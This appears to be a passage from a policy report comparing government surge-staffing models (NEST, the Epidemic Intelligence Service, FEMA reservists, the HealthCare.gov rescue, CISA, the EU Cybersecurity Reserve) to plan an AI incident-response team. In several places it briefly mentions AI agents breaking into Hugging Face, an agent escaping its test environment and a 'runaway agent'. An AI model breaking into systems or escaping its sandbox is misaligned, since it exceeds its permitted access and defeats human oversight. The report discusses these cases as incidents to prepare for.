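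The first NEST group left on 8 March and the last about two weeks later. The whole operation took 84 days and recovered about 65 kg of the satellite. The Department of Energy has claimed that the team recovered more than 90% of the reactor's radioactive material. That is hard to reconcile with the studies Dean and Lackenbauer cite, which concluded that most of the uranium stayed in the upper atmosphere. Canada billed the Soviet Union for $6.1 million and settled for $3 million in 1981.

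NEST arrived on the first day, but it had seven weeks to prepare and its aircraft were already loaded, so this is weak evidence of how quickly it normally activates. Canadian scientists arrived just as early with less than a day's notice. One of them, Bob Grasty of the Geological Survey of Canada, was an expert in finding uranium from the air. The Survey sent him with a new spectrometer designed for mapping uranium deposits, and that instrument was the first to detect debris. People from a neighbouring field were extremely useful in this search, at least when they brought the right instrument.

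The seven weeks and NEST's earlier training mattered more later. When the Americans left, Canada had too few civilian specialists to replace them. Its scientists came and went so quickly that the soldiers rarely recognized them, and the military team had to fill gaps with its own people. Decisions were also slow because soldiers reported to an air headquarters in Winnipeg and civilians to their own departments in Ottawa. In their report, officers at the Edmonton base recommended planning the whole task force in advance and finding a way to call up scientists from industry or universities, somewhat like a reserve.

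### Why both teams lasted

The EIS and NEST each have a parent institution that needs the same skills every day. The CDC would want outbreak investigators even if nobody had feared a biological attack, and the weapons laboratories would employ nuclear physicists without the threat against Boston. The corps' parent was the State Department, whose ordinary work, diplomacy, rarely called for stabilisation experts.

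Regular work also protected the teams during quiet periods. The EIS could point to outbreaks it had solved, and over the years it also took on chronic disease and injuries, according to CDC's *About EIS*. NEST's scientists cost little extra between emergencies because the laboratories already paid them for other work. The corps's idle full-time members were an easier target for cuts.

Both teams have a regular source of recruits, whereas the State Department and USAID had to start a new search each time they needed people for Afghanistan. The EIS takes a new class every year and rejects most applicants. NEST recruits from laboratory staff who are already trained and, where the work requires it, have security clearances.

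These explanations come from three cases, two teams that lasted and one that failed. The threats the teams dealt with may matter as much as how the teams were organized. Epidemics keep happening and nuclear weapons still exist, whereas Washington's interest in rebuilding other countries faded. A team can also decline along with its parent institution, as may yet happen after the cuts at the CDC.

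### How far the likeness to AI goes

NEST's way of staffing would be harder to use for AI, because the people who know most about frontier AI models work mainly for the companies that build them. The leading experts on nuclear bombs already work for the government or its contractors, since the US government created the nuclear weapons industry, owns its laboratories and keeps weapon designs secret. A government could still put scientists from its own laboratories on call, which is why the Energy Department is a possible host for AI reservists. Those scientists would bring clearances and experience with emergency work, but few of them would have trained a frontier model.

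The Soviet Union told the responders in the satellite search very little, but they managed without its help. Because physics is the same in every country, American and Canadian experts understood reactors well enough to learn a good deal from the debris. A Canadian nuclear laboratory worked out the approximate size and power of the Soviet reactor from the recovered fuel. AI responders cannot learn as much from a broken-into server. In the Hugging Face case, the explanation was in OpenAI's records, which outside experts could see only with the company's consent.

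The EIS is probably the better model for recruitment. Langmuir faced a shortage of experts much like the one governments face with AI, and he trained beginners instead of competing for the few experts available. An AI version might recruit people with a few years of experience in software or cyber security for two years, train them for a month and post them to agencies that run important public systems. With 20 recruits a year, the government would have 40 officers at a time, and about 180 people would have completed the program after ten years.

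This would work only if the officers had enough to do and someone to learn from. EIS officers learn from CDC epidemiologists while investigating a steady flow of real outbreaks, many of them small. An AI service would need a similar flow of small incidents, which depends on companies reporting them. In quiet weeks, its officers could test models. The service would also need teachers who understand frontier systems, and at first most would have to come from the companies. Many officers would probably go to work for the same companies afterwards. This would be a smaller loss to the government if it could call them back in an emergency that did not involve their employer.

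## Disaster reservists at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates the US government's response to hurricanes, floods and other disasters. About a third of its employees are reservists, who work only when it calls them up. It can also draw on the Surge Capacity Force, a standby roster of volunteers from other agencies. Unlike the Civilian Response Corps, both have deployed thousands of people. But FEMA has repeatedly run short of staff when disasters overlapped, and since January 2025 it has lost people much faster than it has hired them.

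### Who works for FEMA

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined FEMA's staffing for more than a decade. The counts below come from its reports *FEMA Disaster Workforce* (2023) and *FEMA Workforce* (2026).

| Type of staff | Terms | October 2021 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent and other staff | Mostly permanent; they run the agency day to day and can deploy | 5,101 | 4,481 |
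| On-call response staff | Full time, usually on renewable terms of two to four years | 8,802 | 9,808 |
| Reservists | Intermittent work, on appointments of up to two years | 7,869 | 6,674 |
| Local hires | Residents of a disaster area, on renewable terms of 120 days | 830 | 5 |
| Total | | 22,602 | 20,968 |

Disaster law lets FEMA hire reservists and on-call staff outside the usual competition for federal jobs. A manager can hire someone recommended by a colleague or state official if a division chief approves a written justification and the candidate passes an interview and reference checks. On-call staff need a year of specialised experience, but reservists do not. It is unclear how much time this hiring process saves, because FEMA measured its hiring times so inconsistently that GAO judged the figures too unreliable to publish.

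### The Surge Capacity Force, 2006 to 2017

Congress authorised the Surge Capacity Force in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), FEMA's parent department, issued an operating plan in April 2010. The first volunteers deployed after Hurricane Sandy hit New Jersey on 29 October 2012, about six years after authorisation. The plan took more than three of those years. Some of the remaining time may have been spent waiting for a large enough disaster, since the force deploys only when FEMA's own staff cannot cope.

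FEMA (2013) counted 1,194 volunteers in New York and New Jersey, all from DHS agencies. Some of their work needed little specialist knowledge. At the New York field office, for example, 130 of them made more than 19,000 calls to survivors who had reported disabilities or similar needs, and found over 3,000 people who needed further help. But many volunteers had no laptop or access to FEMA's computer systems, and some wore clothing from their regular law enforcement agencies, which may have deterred survivors from approaching them.

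The plan called for volunteers to be ready within 48 hours. FEMA's own staff were quicker, partly because forecasters had predicted the storm. GAO's *FEMA Reservists* (2013) reports that more than 900 were in place before landfall and over 2,300 were at work within three days of it.

In 2017 FEMA needed far more help to respond to hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria and then to wildfires in California. It took in 4,063 volunteers through the Surge Capacity Force, 2,740 from DHS and 1,323 from 34 other agencies. The DHS volunteers were already on a list that FEMA updated every quarter. FEMA had no list or contacts for the other agencies, and many of their officials had never heard of the force, according to *FEMA Needs to Effectively Designate Volunteers and Manage the Surge Capacity Force* (2020), an audit by the DHS inspector general. FEMA had to find contacts, wait for them to recruit volunteers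 and run background checks. To save time, it waived the training that its plan required.

By 26 September, 13 days after the force opened to all agencies, 239 volunteers from outside DHS had deployed (Giaritelli, 2017, *DHS has deployed 239 federal volunteers to help FEMA in hurricane-affected regions*). That was less than a fifth of the number who eventually went, and the deployment came 11 years after Congress authorised the force.

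FEMA committed $109 million to the 2017 deployment, or about $27,000 per volunteer. The money was for travel and overtime, while the volunteers' home agencies kept paying their regular salaries. Deployments lasted up to 45 days. DHS OIG could not determine how well the volunteers performed, because FEMA measured success only by whether it sent as many people as its managers requested.

### The 35% staffing gap

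The Government Accountability Office reported that at the start of fiscal year 2022, FEMA had about 11,400 disaster staff on its books, 35% fewer than its target of 17,670. FEMA set this target itself, so the gap depends on the agency's own view of its needs. Each year, a statistical model estimated how many people FEMA needed, managers in each of its 23 specialties commented on the estimate, and senior officials approved a final number.

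| Start of fiscal year | Disaster staff | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12,096 | 16,290 | 26% |
| 2020 | 13,690 | 16,195 | 15% |
| 2021 | 11,062 | 17,670 | 37% |
| 2022 | 11,401 | 17,670 | 35% |

The staffing gap grew by about 4,100 people during fiscal year 2020, roughly 1,500 because the target rose and the other 2,600 because FEMA lost staff.

FEMA officials blamed the departures mainly on burnout. In 2020 the agency dealt with a record 230 declared emergencies and major disasters, and the pandemic kept staff busy in months that used to be quieter. FEMA also took on unfamiliar work, such as setting up mass vaccination sites and helping families pay for funerals. The explanation is plausible, and GAO had reported in 2020 that many responders were turning down deployments because of burnout or severe field conditions. But the explanation for the departures came from managers,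 and the people who left may have had other reasons.

Staffing levels differed widely between specialties. The group that helps individual survivors had 89% of its target staff, while the groups responsible for logistics, for reducing future risks and for aid to state and local governments had between 44% and 60%. FEMA hoped to meet all its staffing targets by fiscal year 2024 and later moved the date to 2026. The number of specialties with less than 70% of their target staff fell from 13 in October 2023 to nine in November 2024, but FEMA suspended the targets in 2025.

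### When disasters overlap

The number of people FEMA can deploy on a given day can be far smaller than the number on its rolls. Two weeks after Sandy, 67% of its reservists were already working on disasters, another 26% were unavailable, and only 355 people, or 5%, were available for another disaster. When Hurricane Maria made landfall in 2017, after Harvey and Irma, 18 of the 23 specialties had a quarter or less of their staff available, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2022). In 2024, hurricanes Helene and Milton hit the Southeast less than two weeks apart. FEMA deployed 13,500 employees, some not fully trained, and by 1 November only 4% of its disaster staff were available.

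Past disasters also keep FEMA's staff busy. In June 2026 the agency still had work to do on 1,079 declared disasters and emergencies. It began the 2024 hurricane season with 17% of its disaster staff available and the 2025 season with 15%, mainly because the rest were still working on earlier events. When a new disaster happens, FEMA has to move staff away from communities that are still rebuilding.

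Large deployments also strain training. About 30% of the people FEMA sent to Sandy had no formal qualification for a disaster role under the certification system it had launched only weeks before. FEMA expected about 80% of its workforce to hold certificates, but the staff it deployed five years later, in 2017, fell well short of that, according to Federal News Network's *Plagued with harassment, staffing shortages, FEMA vows to invest more*. GAO found that 36% of staff in the 2017 and 2018 seasons started their deployments without an assigned coach, although coaching is FEMA's main way of developing skills in the field.

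### Job protection for reservists

Many reservists have other jobs, and until 2022 they lacked the job protection that military reservists had when called up. The *Civilian Reservist Emergency Workforce Act of 2021* (2022), usually called the CREW Act, changed this when it became law on 29 September 2022. According to *Senate Report 117-44*, the act amends two laws, one on disaster relief and the other on the employment rights of people in the uniformed services. FEMA's reservists now count as members of those services for the purpose of job protection.

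Employers may not dismiss reservists, penalise them or take away their benefits for deploying to disasters and emergencies or attending critical training, according to FEMA's *Employment and Reemployment Protections for Reservists* (2024). The rule applies to every public and private employer in the country, according to a separate FEMA summary. Planners had intended a similar right for the Civilian Response Corps's reserve, which never recruited anyone.

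There is no good evidence that the law has helped recruitment or retention. In April 2023 DHS told GAO that FEMA planned to use the law for both. The number of reservists fell by 15% between October 2021 and April 2026, but that period included a long hiring freeze, so the decline does not show that the law failed. In the years just after the law passed, FEMA grew, hiring 3,952 people in fiscal year 2023 and 4,275 in 2024 while about 2,800 left each year. But these figures include permanent employees, whom the law does not affect, and FEMA had also started a new recruitment plan in November 2022.

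The law also does little about burnout, the reason FEMA officials gave for the losses of 2020. It helps people who want to deploy but fear for their jobs, rather than people who are exhausted after, say, three deployments in a year.

### Cuts since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump froze hiring across the executive branch. More than 4,300 people left FEMA in fiscal year 2025, 55% more than the year before. Between October 2025 and mid-May 2026 another 2,545 left, and FEMA hired 134. About 1,500 of those who left between January 2025 and January 2026 took offers to resign or retire voluntarily. Losses were especially heavy among senior executives. FEMA normally had 95 to 100 of them and lost about 13 a year, but 58 left in those 12 months.

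FEMA also let the terms of about 150 on-call staff expire in January 2026. By May it was offering them new appointments, and 94 had accepted. Court filings cited by GAO describe a December 2025 staffing plan that would have cut the agency to 11,383 people, although its offices had recommended keeping about 23,000. GAO found no sign that FEMA had based the reduction on an analysis of its needs. The hiring freeze partly ended on 18 May 2026, when FEMA began recruiting for selected priority positions.

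The Surge Capacity Force shrank at the same time. In June 2025 FEMA officials planned to use it to fill gaps in FEMA's workforce, but the agencies that supply its volunteers were losing staff too. About 240 volunteers were expected to be available for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 a year earlier. The force sent about 4,000 in 2017.

The effect of the cuts on disaster response is harder to show. After floods killed more than 130 people in Texas in July 2025, survivors who rang FEMA's call centres faced long waits, and many calls went unanswered. FEMA had cut the extra support for these centres by about half earlier that year. Officials said they did this because call volumes were returning to normal and they wanted to concentrate on older disasters, so the government-wide cuts may not have been the cause. When the floods began, 15% of disaster staff were available, which was also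 only slightly lower than the share at the start of the previous year's hurricane season.

FEMA never assessed how the departures would affect its capacity, and GAO published its audit on 4 August 2026, before hurricane season usually peaks, so the audit's evidence is mostly about readiness. Officials at headquarters and in seven of FEMA's ten regions reported losing leaders and institutional knowledge, and officials in one region expected inexperience to make large disaster responses harder and less efficient. These accounts are reasonable grounds for concern, but they do not show how FEMA would perform in another season like 2024.

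### What would carry over to AI experts

Job protection would probably matter to AI reservists as well, since most would have private employers. A right to return to work costs the government little, though nobody has shown that it attracts recruits. Job protection would not resolve the conflict of interest when an incident involved the reservist's own company.

The case for training people in advance is stronger. In 2017 FEMA tried to recruit, vet and prepare volunteers from outside DHS during the emergency, and after 13 days it had sent 239 of them. By comparison, the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about three days. Members of an AI reserve would need background checks, training, access to government systems and suitable computers before an incident.

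AI incident responders are likely to suffer call-up fatigue too, particularly if the same few experts handle every incident. Investigations can outlast the emergency by months, so a team might still be working on one case when the next incident occurs. The Environmental Protection Agency has a similar problem with the on-scene coordinators who lead its response to spills and other contamination. It has only about 210 to 260 of them and has struggled as disasters have become more frequent, according to HSToday's summary of a 2025 GAO audit.

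FEMA's size also makes it a poor guide for a small AI team. When only 5% of its reservists were free after Hurricane Sandy, FEMA still had 355 people to send. A 40-person AI team with 5% of its members free would have two, and they might not have the right skills. The team would need to hold some people back from each incident or arrange outside help before it ran out of people.

FEMA can also replace one worker with another far more easily than an AI response team could. An airport screener can learn fairly quickly to telephone survivors, but could not learn in a few days to work out why an AI agent had escaped its test environment. In an AI incident, a general roster of federal employees could therefore send notifications, staff phone lines and support victims, but specialists would still have to diagnose the problem.

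Another difference is that Surge Capacity Force volunteers keep their federal salaries while they are away, so they lose little money by going. An AI researcher on leave from a private company might lose most of a much larger salary, because the law that protects reservists' jobs does not generally require employers to keep paying them. The government might be able to afford closer to market rates for a few dozen people for short periods. If it instead asked the companies to make up the difference, reservists would be investigating AI incidents while an AI company paid part of their salaries.

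## Bringing technologists into the US government

FEMA's Surge Capacity Force moves government employees from one agency to another. Most AI specialists work outside government, so the government has to hire or borrow them to get their help. In October 2013, the White House had outside engineers working on the failing HealthCare.gov website a week after the first phone call. In 2014, Congress let DHS, FEMA's parent department, hire cyber specialists under special rules, but the department took more than seven years to hire the first one.

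### The HealthCare.gov rescue

HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans buy insurance under the Obamacare health law, barely worked when it opened on 1 October 2013. That month, 26,794 people enrolled through it, 90% fewer than the administration had expected, according to Time's *Obama's Trauma Team*. Private contractors had built the site for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal health insurance agency.

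The White House gave the problem to Todd Park, its chief technology officer, and Jeffrey Zients, a business executive who was about to become the president's economic adviser. They first had to find out whether the site was worth saving. On 11 October Park called Civis, a data company in Chicago where the engineer Gabriel Burt worked. Mikey Dickerson, who kept large websites running for Google and had worked on President Obama's campaigns, was visiting. He and Burt decided to go to Washington and began listing other people who might help.

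The first group met outside the West Wing at 7.15 a.m. on 18 October. Smith (2023), who was there, counts seven members, including Dickerson, who joined by speakerphone later that day. Four came from outside government, and three, including Park, already worked in it. By the afternoon Burt was in Maryland at the headquarters of QSSI, one of the site's contractors.

None of the outsiders could have gone through ordinary federal hiring in a week. Dickerson took leave from Google, according to the biography for Dickerson's talk *One Year After the healthcare.gov Meltdown*. Another rescuer seems to have expected no pay.

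The group found that the people running HealthCare.gov had no dashboard for quickly checking how the site was performing, so it built one that night. A few days later Mike Abbott, another engineer Zients had consulted, tried and failed to work out who had been in charge of the launch. He saw contractors quarrelling and no one taking responsibility, and Time reports that he told Zients to put someone in charge. Dickerson took the job. The contractors' engineers were embarrassed by the site and glad of the help.

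The enlarged team then released fixes faster while upgrading the hardware. Engineers normally avoid doing both at once, because when something breaks they cannot tell which change caused it. By 1 December they had fixed more than 400 bugs. The site was up 95% of the time, compared with 43% at the start of November, and the error rate had fallen from 6% to 0.5%. At least 50,000 people could use it at the same time.

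Those numbers came from Zients, who had a strong incentive to report success, but enrolment supports them. The U.S. Digital Service's *Stabilizing and Improving HealthCare.gov* reports that more than 8 million people had signed up by the end of the first enrolment period in March 2014.

In August 2014, ten months after the rescue began, the White House created the US Digital Service to send similar small teams to other government projects. Dickerson became its head, and its staff helped CMS with the website through the next two enrolment periods. Two of the original seven, Greg Gershman and Paul Smith, instead founded a company, Ad Hoc, which they named after the "ad hoc team" they had belonged to, according to the company's *The HealthCare.gov rescue* (2016).

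### Seven years to open a hiring system

DHS used the special rules that Congress approved for it in 2014 to create the Cybersecurity Talent Management System, which opened in November 2021. Under this system, DHS offered higher pay and simpler applications, and judged candidates more on aptitude than on credentials.

Another law from 2014 shows how unprepared the department was. It told DHS to work out which of its jobs involved cybersecurity and which skills it lacked. GAO checked its progress as of December 2017:

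| Task | Due | Progress by December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a procedure for identifying cyber jobs | March 2015 | Finished April 2016 |
| Identify every cyber job and its specialty | September 2015 | Unfinished |
| Give each job a code | September 2015 | Unfinished |
| Report critical shortages to Congress | June 2016 | Not addressed |

A department will struggle to design new pay and entrance tests for cyber jobs it has not listed, so the missing list probably delayed the hiring system too. But it explains the first three years of the delay much better than the last four. Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, offered no real excuse in June 2024. His written testimony, Hysen (2024), called the system one of the department's "most innovative and successful tools" for attracting cyber talent. In the same week, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow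 Cybersecurity Hiring Program*, he admitted that "it took us too long" to launch it and begin hiring.

Hiring was slow even after the system opened.

| Date | Months after opening | People hired |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 6 | 1 |
| August 2022 | 9 | 4 |
| April 2023 | 17 | 80 |
| June 2024 | 31 | 189 still in post |

The goal for the first fiscal year, which ended in September 2022, was 150 hires according to Defense One's *Almost No One Has Been Hired Through DHS' Much-Hyped Cyber Talent Program* (2022), but 150 offers according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). By June 2024 the department had made 345 offers, according to Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot* (2024). The gap between offers and the 189 people in post presumably includes people who declined, had already left or were still waiting to start.

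One official involved blamed the slow hiring on the labour market, telling Government Executive (2022) that only so many Americans can do expert work in some areas of cybersecurity and that every other employer wanted them too. That was true, but the Department of Homeland Security had hired much faster just before the system opened. In 2021, a 60-day drive filled 12% of its more than 2,000 cyber vacancies, according to a statement by Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas in Security Magazine. That is at least 240 jobs, more than the special system had filled after two and a half years.

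The comparison is rough because the 60-day drive covered all kinds of cyber jobs and Mayorkas was announcing a success. Still, the drive suggests that pressure from senior officials can speed up hiring even without special rules. Deputy Secretary of State Jacob Lew's weekly calls seem to have had a similar effect on hiring for the Afghanistan surge.

### Why the rescue was faster

The comparison with HealthCare.gov is somewhat unfair to DHS, which had to build a permanent personnel system for several agencies, while Park needed a handful of people for a few weeks. But Park also had four advantages that no hiring law could have provided.

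The first was authority. The president's most important domestic policy was failing in public, and Zients was free to add whatever people or equipment the team asked for. Adding people could not always speed up the work, since ten programmers cannot finish a ten-day fix in one day. But no manager could refuse to cooperate with the team, the way embassies had refused to use the Civilian Response Corps.

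Park also knew whom to call. Some of the recruits had worked for Obama's campaigns and already trusted one another, and Abbott knew Dickerson by reputation. This saved weeks of advertising and interviews, but it drew on a narrow group of people and would have worked less well for a president with fewer friends in the technology industry. A permanent team that chose its members this way would soon face complaints about favouritism.

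HealthCare.gov was a busy website with too little capacity and too many errors, the sort of problem Dickerson had handled at Google, so an engineer arriving at QSSI could be useful on the first day. The people investigating the agents that attacked Hugging Face had much less experience to draw on, because hardly anyone had seen such an attack before.

Finally, the government was paying for the site and could let the engineers see all of it. It could not do the same with an AI developer's records. Dickerson's employer, Google, also had little to gain or lose from a health insurance website.

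The rescue team activated quickly, starting work seven days after Park's call. That would have been too late to stop the break-in at Hugging Face but soon enough to help diagnose it. The team then took six weeks to repair the site, which would be far too long to contain a runaway agent.

After the rescue, the engineers went back to their jobs or started new ones, and the government had no arrangement to bring them back in another emergency. The US Digital Service kept the idea of small expert teams, but it was a permanent office with its own projects. Because it belonged to the White House, a later president could easily give it a different purpose.

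### Hiring and closures, 2023 to 2025

The Biden administration tried to recruit AI specialists across the government. Its AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. The surge hired much faster than the DHS system, but its recruits were spread over dozens of agencies, so few agencies would have had a full team. The US Digital Corps, which the same administration set up in 2021 for people starting their careers, had 70 fellows in its 2024 intake.

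The second Trump administration closed or converted several of the offices that had brought technologists into government. It renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, after its cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency. In March 2025, the General Services Administration shut down 18F, its in-house team of software specialists (Federal News Network, *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*, 2025).

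Far more technologists left through the general cuts. Nearly 378,000 employees left 22 large agencies in 2025, according to GAO. By May 2026, the government had lost more than 16,500 people in information technology jobs since President Trump took office, or about 66 for every person hired in the AI Talent Surge. Most of them were probably not AI experts, but responding to an AI incident would also require people who run government networks and can explain those networks to investigators.

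### The US Tech Force

In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two years each. They would modernise agencies' software and data, and could then try to stay in government or leave for a company. Particle.news' *U.S. Tech Force Launches to Hire 1,000 Early-Career Technologists*, a summary of press reports, gives salaries of roughly $130,000 to $195,000. That is generous for a junior federal employee but would not attract many senior AI researchers.

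OPM tried to save time by screening applicants centrally. A 2016 law lets one agency assess candidates for a type of job and share the list with others, which can hire from it without starting again. By mid-April 2026, OPM had sent agencies three lists with just over 700 names, including 353 software engineers and 201 data scientists, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*.

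Getting recruits into their jobs took longer. In May the programme's director, Kevin Hennecken, said that agencies had hired about 200 people but only about ten had started. He expected more than 100 to be at work by June, but only about 60 were. On 17 November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, put the number at "just about 500", according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). This was half the original goal after 11 months, though it matched the top of the range Hennecken had hoped to reach by the end of summer.

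Officials gave different reasons for the delays. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, blamed the steps between selecting people and letting them start work. The housing department praised the candidates, but its managers were only beginning background checks in May because they had first needed to overhaul their hiring process. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud services, wrote in an August post that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave after the post.

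Even so, 500 people in 11 months is far better than DHS managed with a system designed for speed. Most of the difference may be because the Tech Force recruits mainly junior generalists, who are much easier to find than the experienced cyber specialists DHS wanted. OPM also screened candidates once for everyone, and the White House cared about the result.

A smaller part of the programme comes closer to what an AI response team would need. Companies can lend the government experienced managers, who take unpaid leave from their employers. More than 15 were being considered in May, when the first was about to start at OPM. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel approved letting them keep company shares they have earned but not yet received, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*.

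Letting technologists on loan to the government keep their unvested company shares removes one of the main reasons to refuse, since those shares could be worth more than the salary. But they still stand to gain if their employer does well. This may not matter much for someone repairing a benefits system, but an OpenAI manager with unvested shares could lose money by finding that OpenAI had caused an AI incident. The government would need to keep that manager off cases involving OpenAI and perhaps its competitors.

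Junior recruits may also have conflicts of interest. By June 2026 the programme had 37 partner companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* does not list Anthropic. Partners provide training, nominate employees for temporary service and help recruits find jobs afterwards. A recruit who hopes to work for a partner in 18 months has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

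Tech Force's two-year posts resemble those of the Epidemic Intelligence Service, but the disease investigators train together and learn by responding to outbreaks. Tech Force recruits join separate agencies to do ordinary software work. The programme could still supply staff for an AI response team. Kupor said in November that he wanted more recruitment drives for individual departments, like NASA Force, which OPM launched in March.

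### The cyber agency loses a quarter of its staff

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, protects civilian government networks and helps companies and local governments deal with cyberattacks. If an AI agent broke into a hospital or a water company, CISA would be an obvious place to ask for help.

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 in December, according to MeriTalk, a fall of about 28%. Most of the departures came early. About 600 people accepted a single offer of paid departure that spring, and total losses had reached about 1,000 by the start of June, according to Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025). The common claim that CISA lost a third of its staff comes from that report. A third is slightly more than the official numbers suggest, perhaps because the report started from a different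 count.

The losses included people who deal with incidents. CISA's Cybersecurity Division reportedly lost nearly 200 staff. According to TechTarget, the number of field advisers, who connect organisations around the country with federal help, fell from 164 to about 97. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, told Axios in July 2025 that many regional employees had left and were unlikely to be replaced, which could weaken incident response. CISA also ended contracts connected with its red teams, the specialists who attack networks to find weaknesses. It denied laying off the teams and said their work continued without interruption.

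Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, gave conflicting accounts of the damage. In a memo to staff on 5 November 2025, obtained by Cybersecurity Dive, he wrote that the cuts had limited CISA's ability to support national security and that about 40% of posts in key areas were vacant. Yet he also told a House committee that "we have the staff that we need", according to Utility Dive. I give the memo more weight because in it he was explaining to his own employees why CISA had to hire, whereas at the hearing he was defending the cuts.

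A funding shutdown in early 2026 made matters worse. CISA sent home 60% of its remaining workforce and mostly dealt with imminent threats, according to Semafor's *Hackers hit Patel email while cyber defenses weakened by shutdown*. The agency stopped much of the work that might prevent future emergencies. During the shutdown, hackers linked to Iran claimed an attack on the medical device company Stryker that wiped 200,000 devices and delayed operations.

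It is hard to say how much slower or worse CISA's help has become. Former officials and industry sources told CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* that organisations which used to call CISA were turning to consultants, industry groups and other governments. This is worrying for a response agency, since the Civilian Response Corps also suffered when embassies stopped expecting it to help. But many of the sources were anonymous, and people who have lost their jobs may judge the agency harshly. House Democrats acknowledged that "little is known" about the effect on CISA's services in their August 2026 letter asking GAO to investigate (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026).

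By then the administration had begun to reverse course. In March 2026 CISA announced plans to hire more than 300 people. In June Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that he wanted about 600 and that rebuilding would take about 12 months or longer after the Senate confirmed a new director. But the administration's budget proposal for 2027 would have abolished nearly 900 more posts, according to MeriTalk's *Mullin*.

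In September, around 250 CISA recruits had passed screening and were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). On 25 November, the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 essential staff and would hire over 400 more in the coming months, with the usual hiring limits waived. The first 200 arrived about eight months after the hiring plan, even though the agency already had offices, managers and a budget.

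Even then, CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to figures cited at a 19 November congressional hearing and reported in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Either the figures were out of date or people were still leaving almost as fast as the agency could replace them. New recruits will also take time to learn what their predecessors knew. Those who left include David Stern, the main force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment.

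## The European Union's contracted cyber responders and its AI Office

Since 2024 the European Union (EU) has built two bodies that could help in an AI incident. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve consists of private security firms under contract to help with large cyberattacks. It was first deployed about nine months after the EU signed the law creating it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI law and can demand records from AI developers. It has about 40 staff working on AI safety but no known team it could send to an incident.

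### Buying a reserve, 2023 to 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive, originally proposed to "gradually build" a reserve from the services of trusted private firms. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had bought such services before. One earlier tender sought firms for all 27 member states and offered up to €900,000 per country over three years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 April 2023 | The Commission proposes the Cyber Solidarity Act |
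| 6 March 2024 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement |
| 19 December 2024 | Parliament and the member states sign the law |
| 4 February 2025 | The law enters into force |
| 26 August 2025 | The Commission signs a funding agreement with ENISA, which will run the reserve |
| September 2025 | First deployment, to Moldova |
| 31 March 2026 | ENISA signs contracts covering Poland |
| 16 April 2026 | ENISA signs contracts covering the EU's own institutions |

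The law's dates come from eucrim's *EU Strengthened Cybersecurity with New Legislative Measures* and EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2025/38* (2025). The funding agreement gave ENISA €36 million over three years, according to the European Commission. That was about a fifth less than the €44.5 million estimated in the version Parliament approved in April 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025). At €12 million a year, the reserve costs roughly as much as a standing team of 40 specialists, but it must serve 27 countries as well as the EU's institutions.

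ENISA expected the reserve to be fully operational by the end of 2025, according to GIT Sicherheit's *ENISA to Manage €36 Million EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025), but it missed that date. The contracts for Poland, which seem to be among the first ENISA signed through ordinary competition, came 15 months after the law. A much bigger ENISA call, worth up to €18 million over four years, sought three firms to cover nine member states. A call that appears to be the same one was still open in May 2026, according to the procurement website Patterno's *IT Cybersecurity Services for the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2026).

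Public purchasing explains much of the delay. ENISA (2026) wrote in a June notice that its standard procedure typically takes eight months. It can take longer if the chosen firms turn out to have owners outside the eligible countries, because ENISA then has to start again.

### The deployment to Moldova

Moldova could not wait eight months because it was due to hold parliamentary elections on 28 September 2025 and expected Russian interference. On 20 May it signed an agreement giving it access to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, according to EU Neighbours East's *Moldova moves closer to joining EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). On 14 July the member states authorised one year of support through the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1458* (2025). The reserve deployed to Moldova in September, according to ENISA's *Is any non-EU country eligible to receive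 support*.

ENISA probably hired the firms through an urgent purchase without the usual open competition. It had set aside €500,000, half for Moldova and half for Ukraine, which had suddenly lost support from elsewhere. ENISA received four bids for the Ukrainian half but closed it without choosing a winner. Ukraine gained access to the reserve only in June 2026, according to The Record's *EU grants Ukraine access to cybersecurity reserve for major attacks*. An emergency exemption can shorten the paperwork, but the buyer still has to find a suitable firm.

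Moldova is the only deployment on the public record, and it is weak evidence of how fast the reserve can respond. The election date was known in advance, and about four months passed between the agreement and the deployment. Government employees had also done similar work there during the 2024 presidential election, when eight EU countries sent their own cyber experts to Chisinau to look for weaknesses in government systems, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence.

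### Who can call for help, and how quickly it comes

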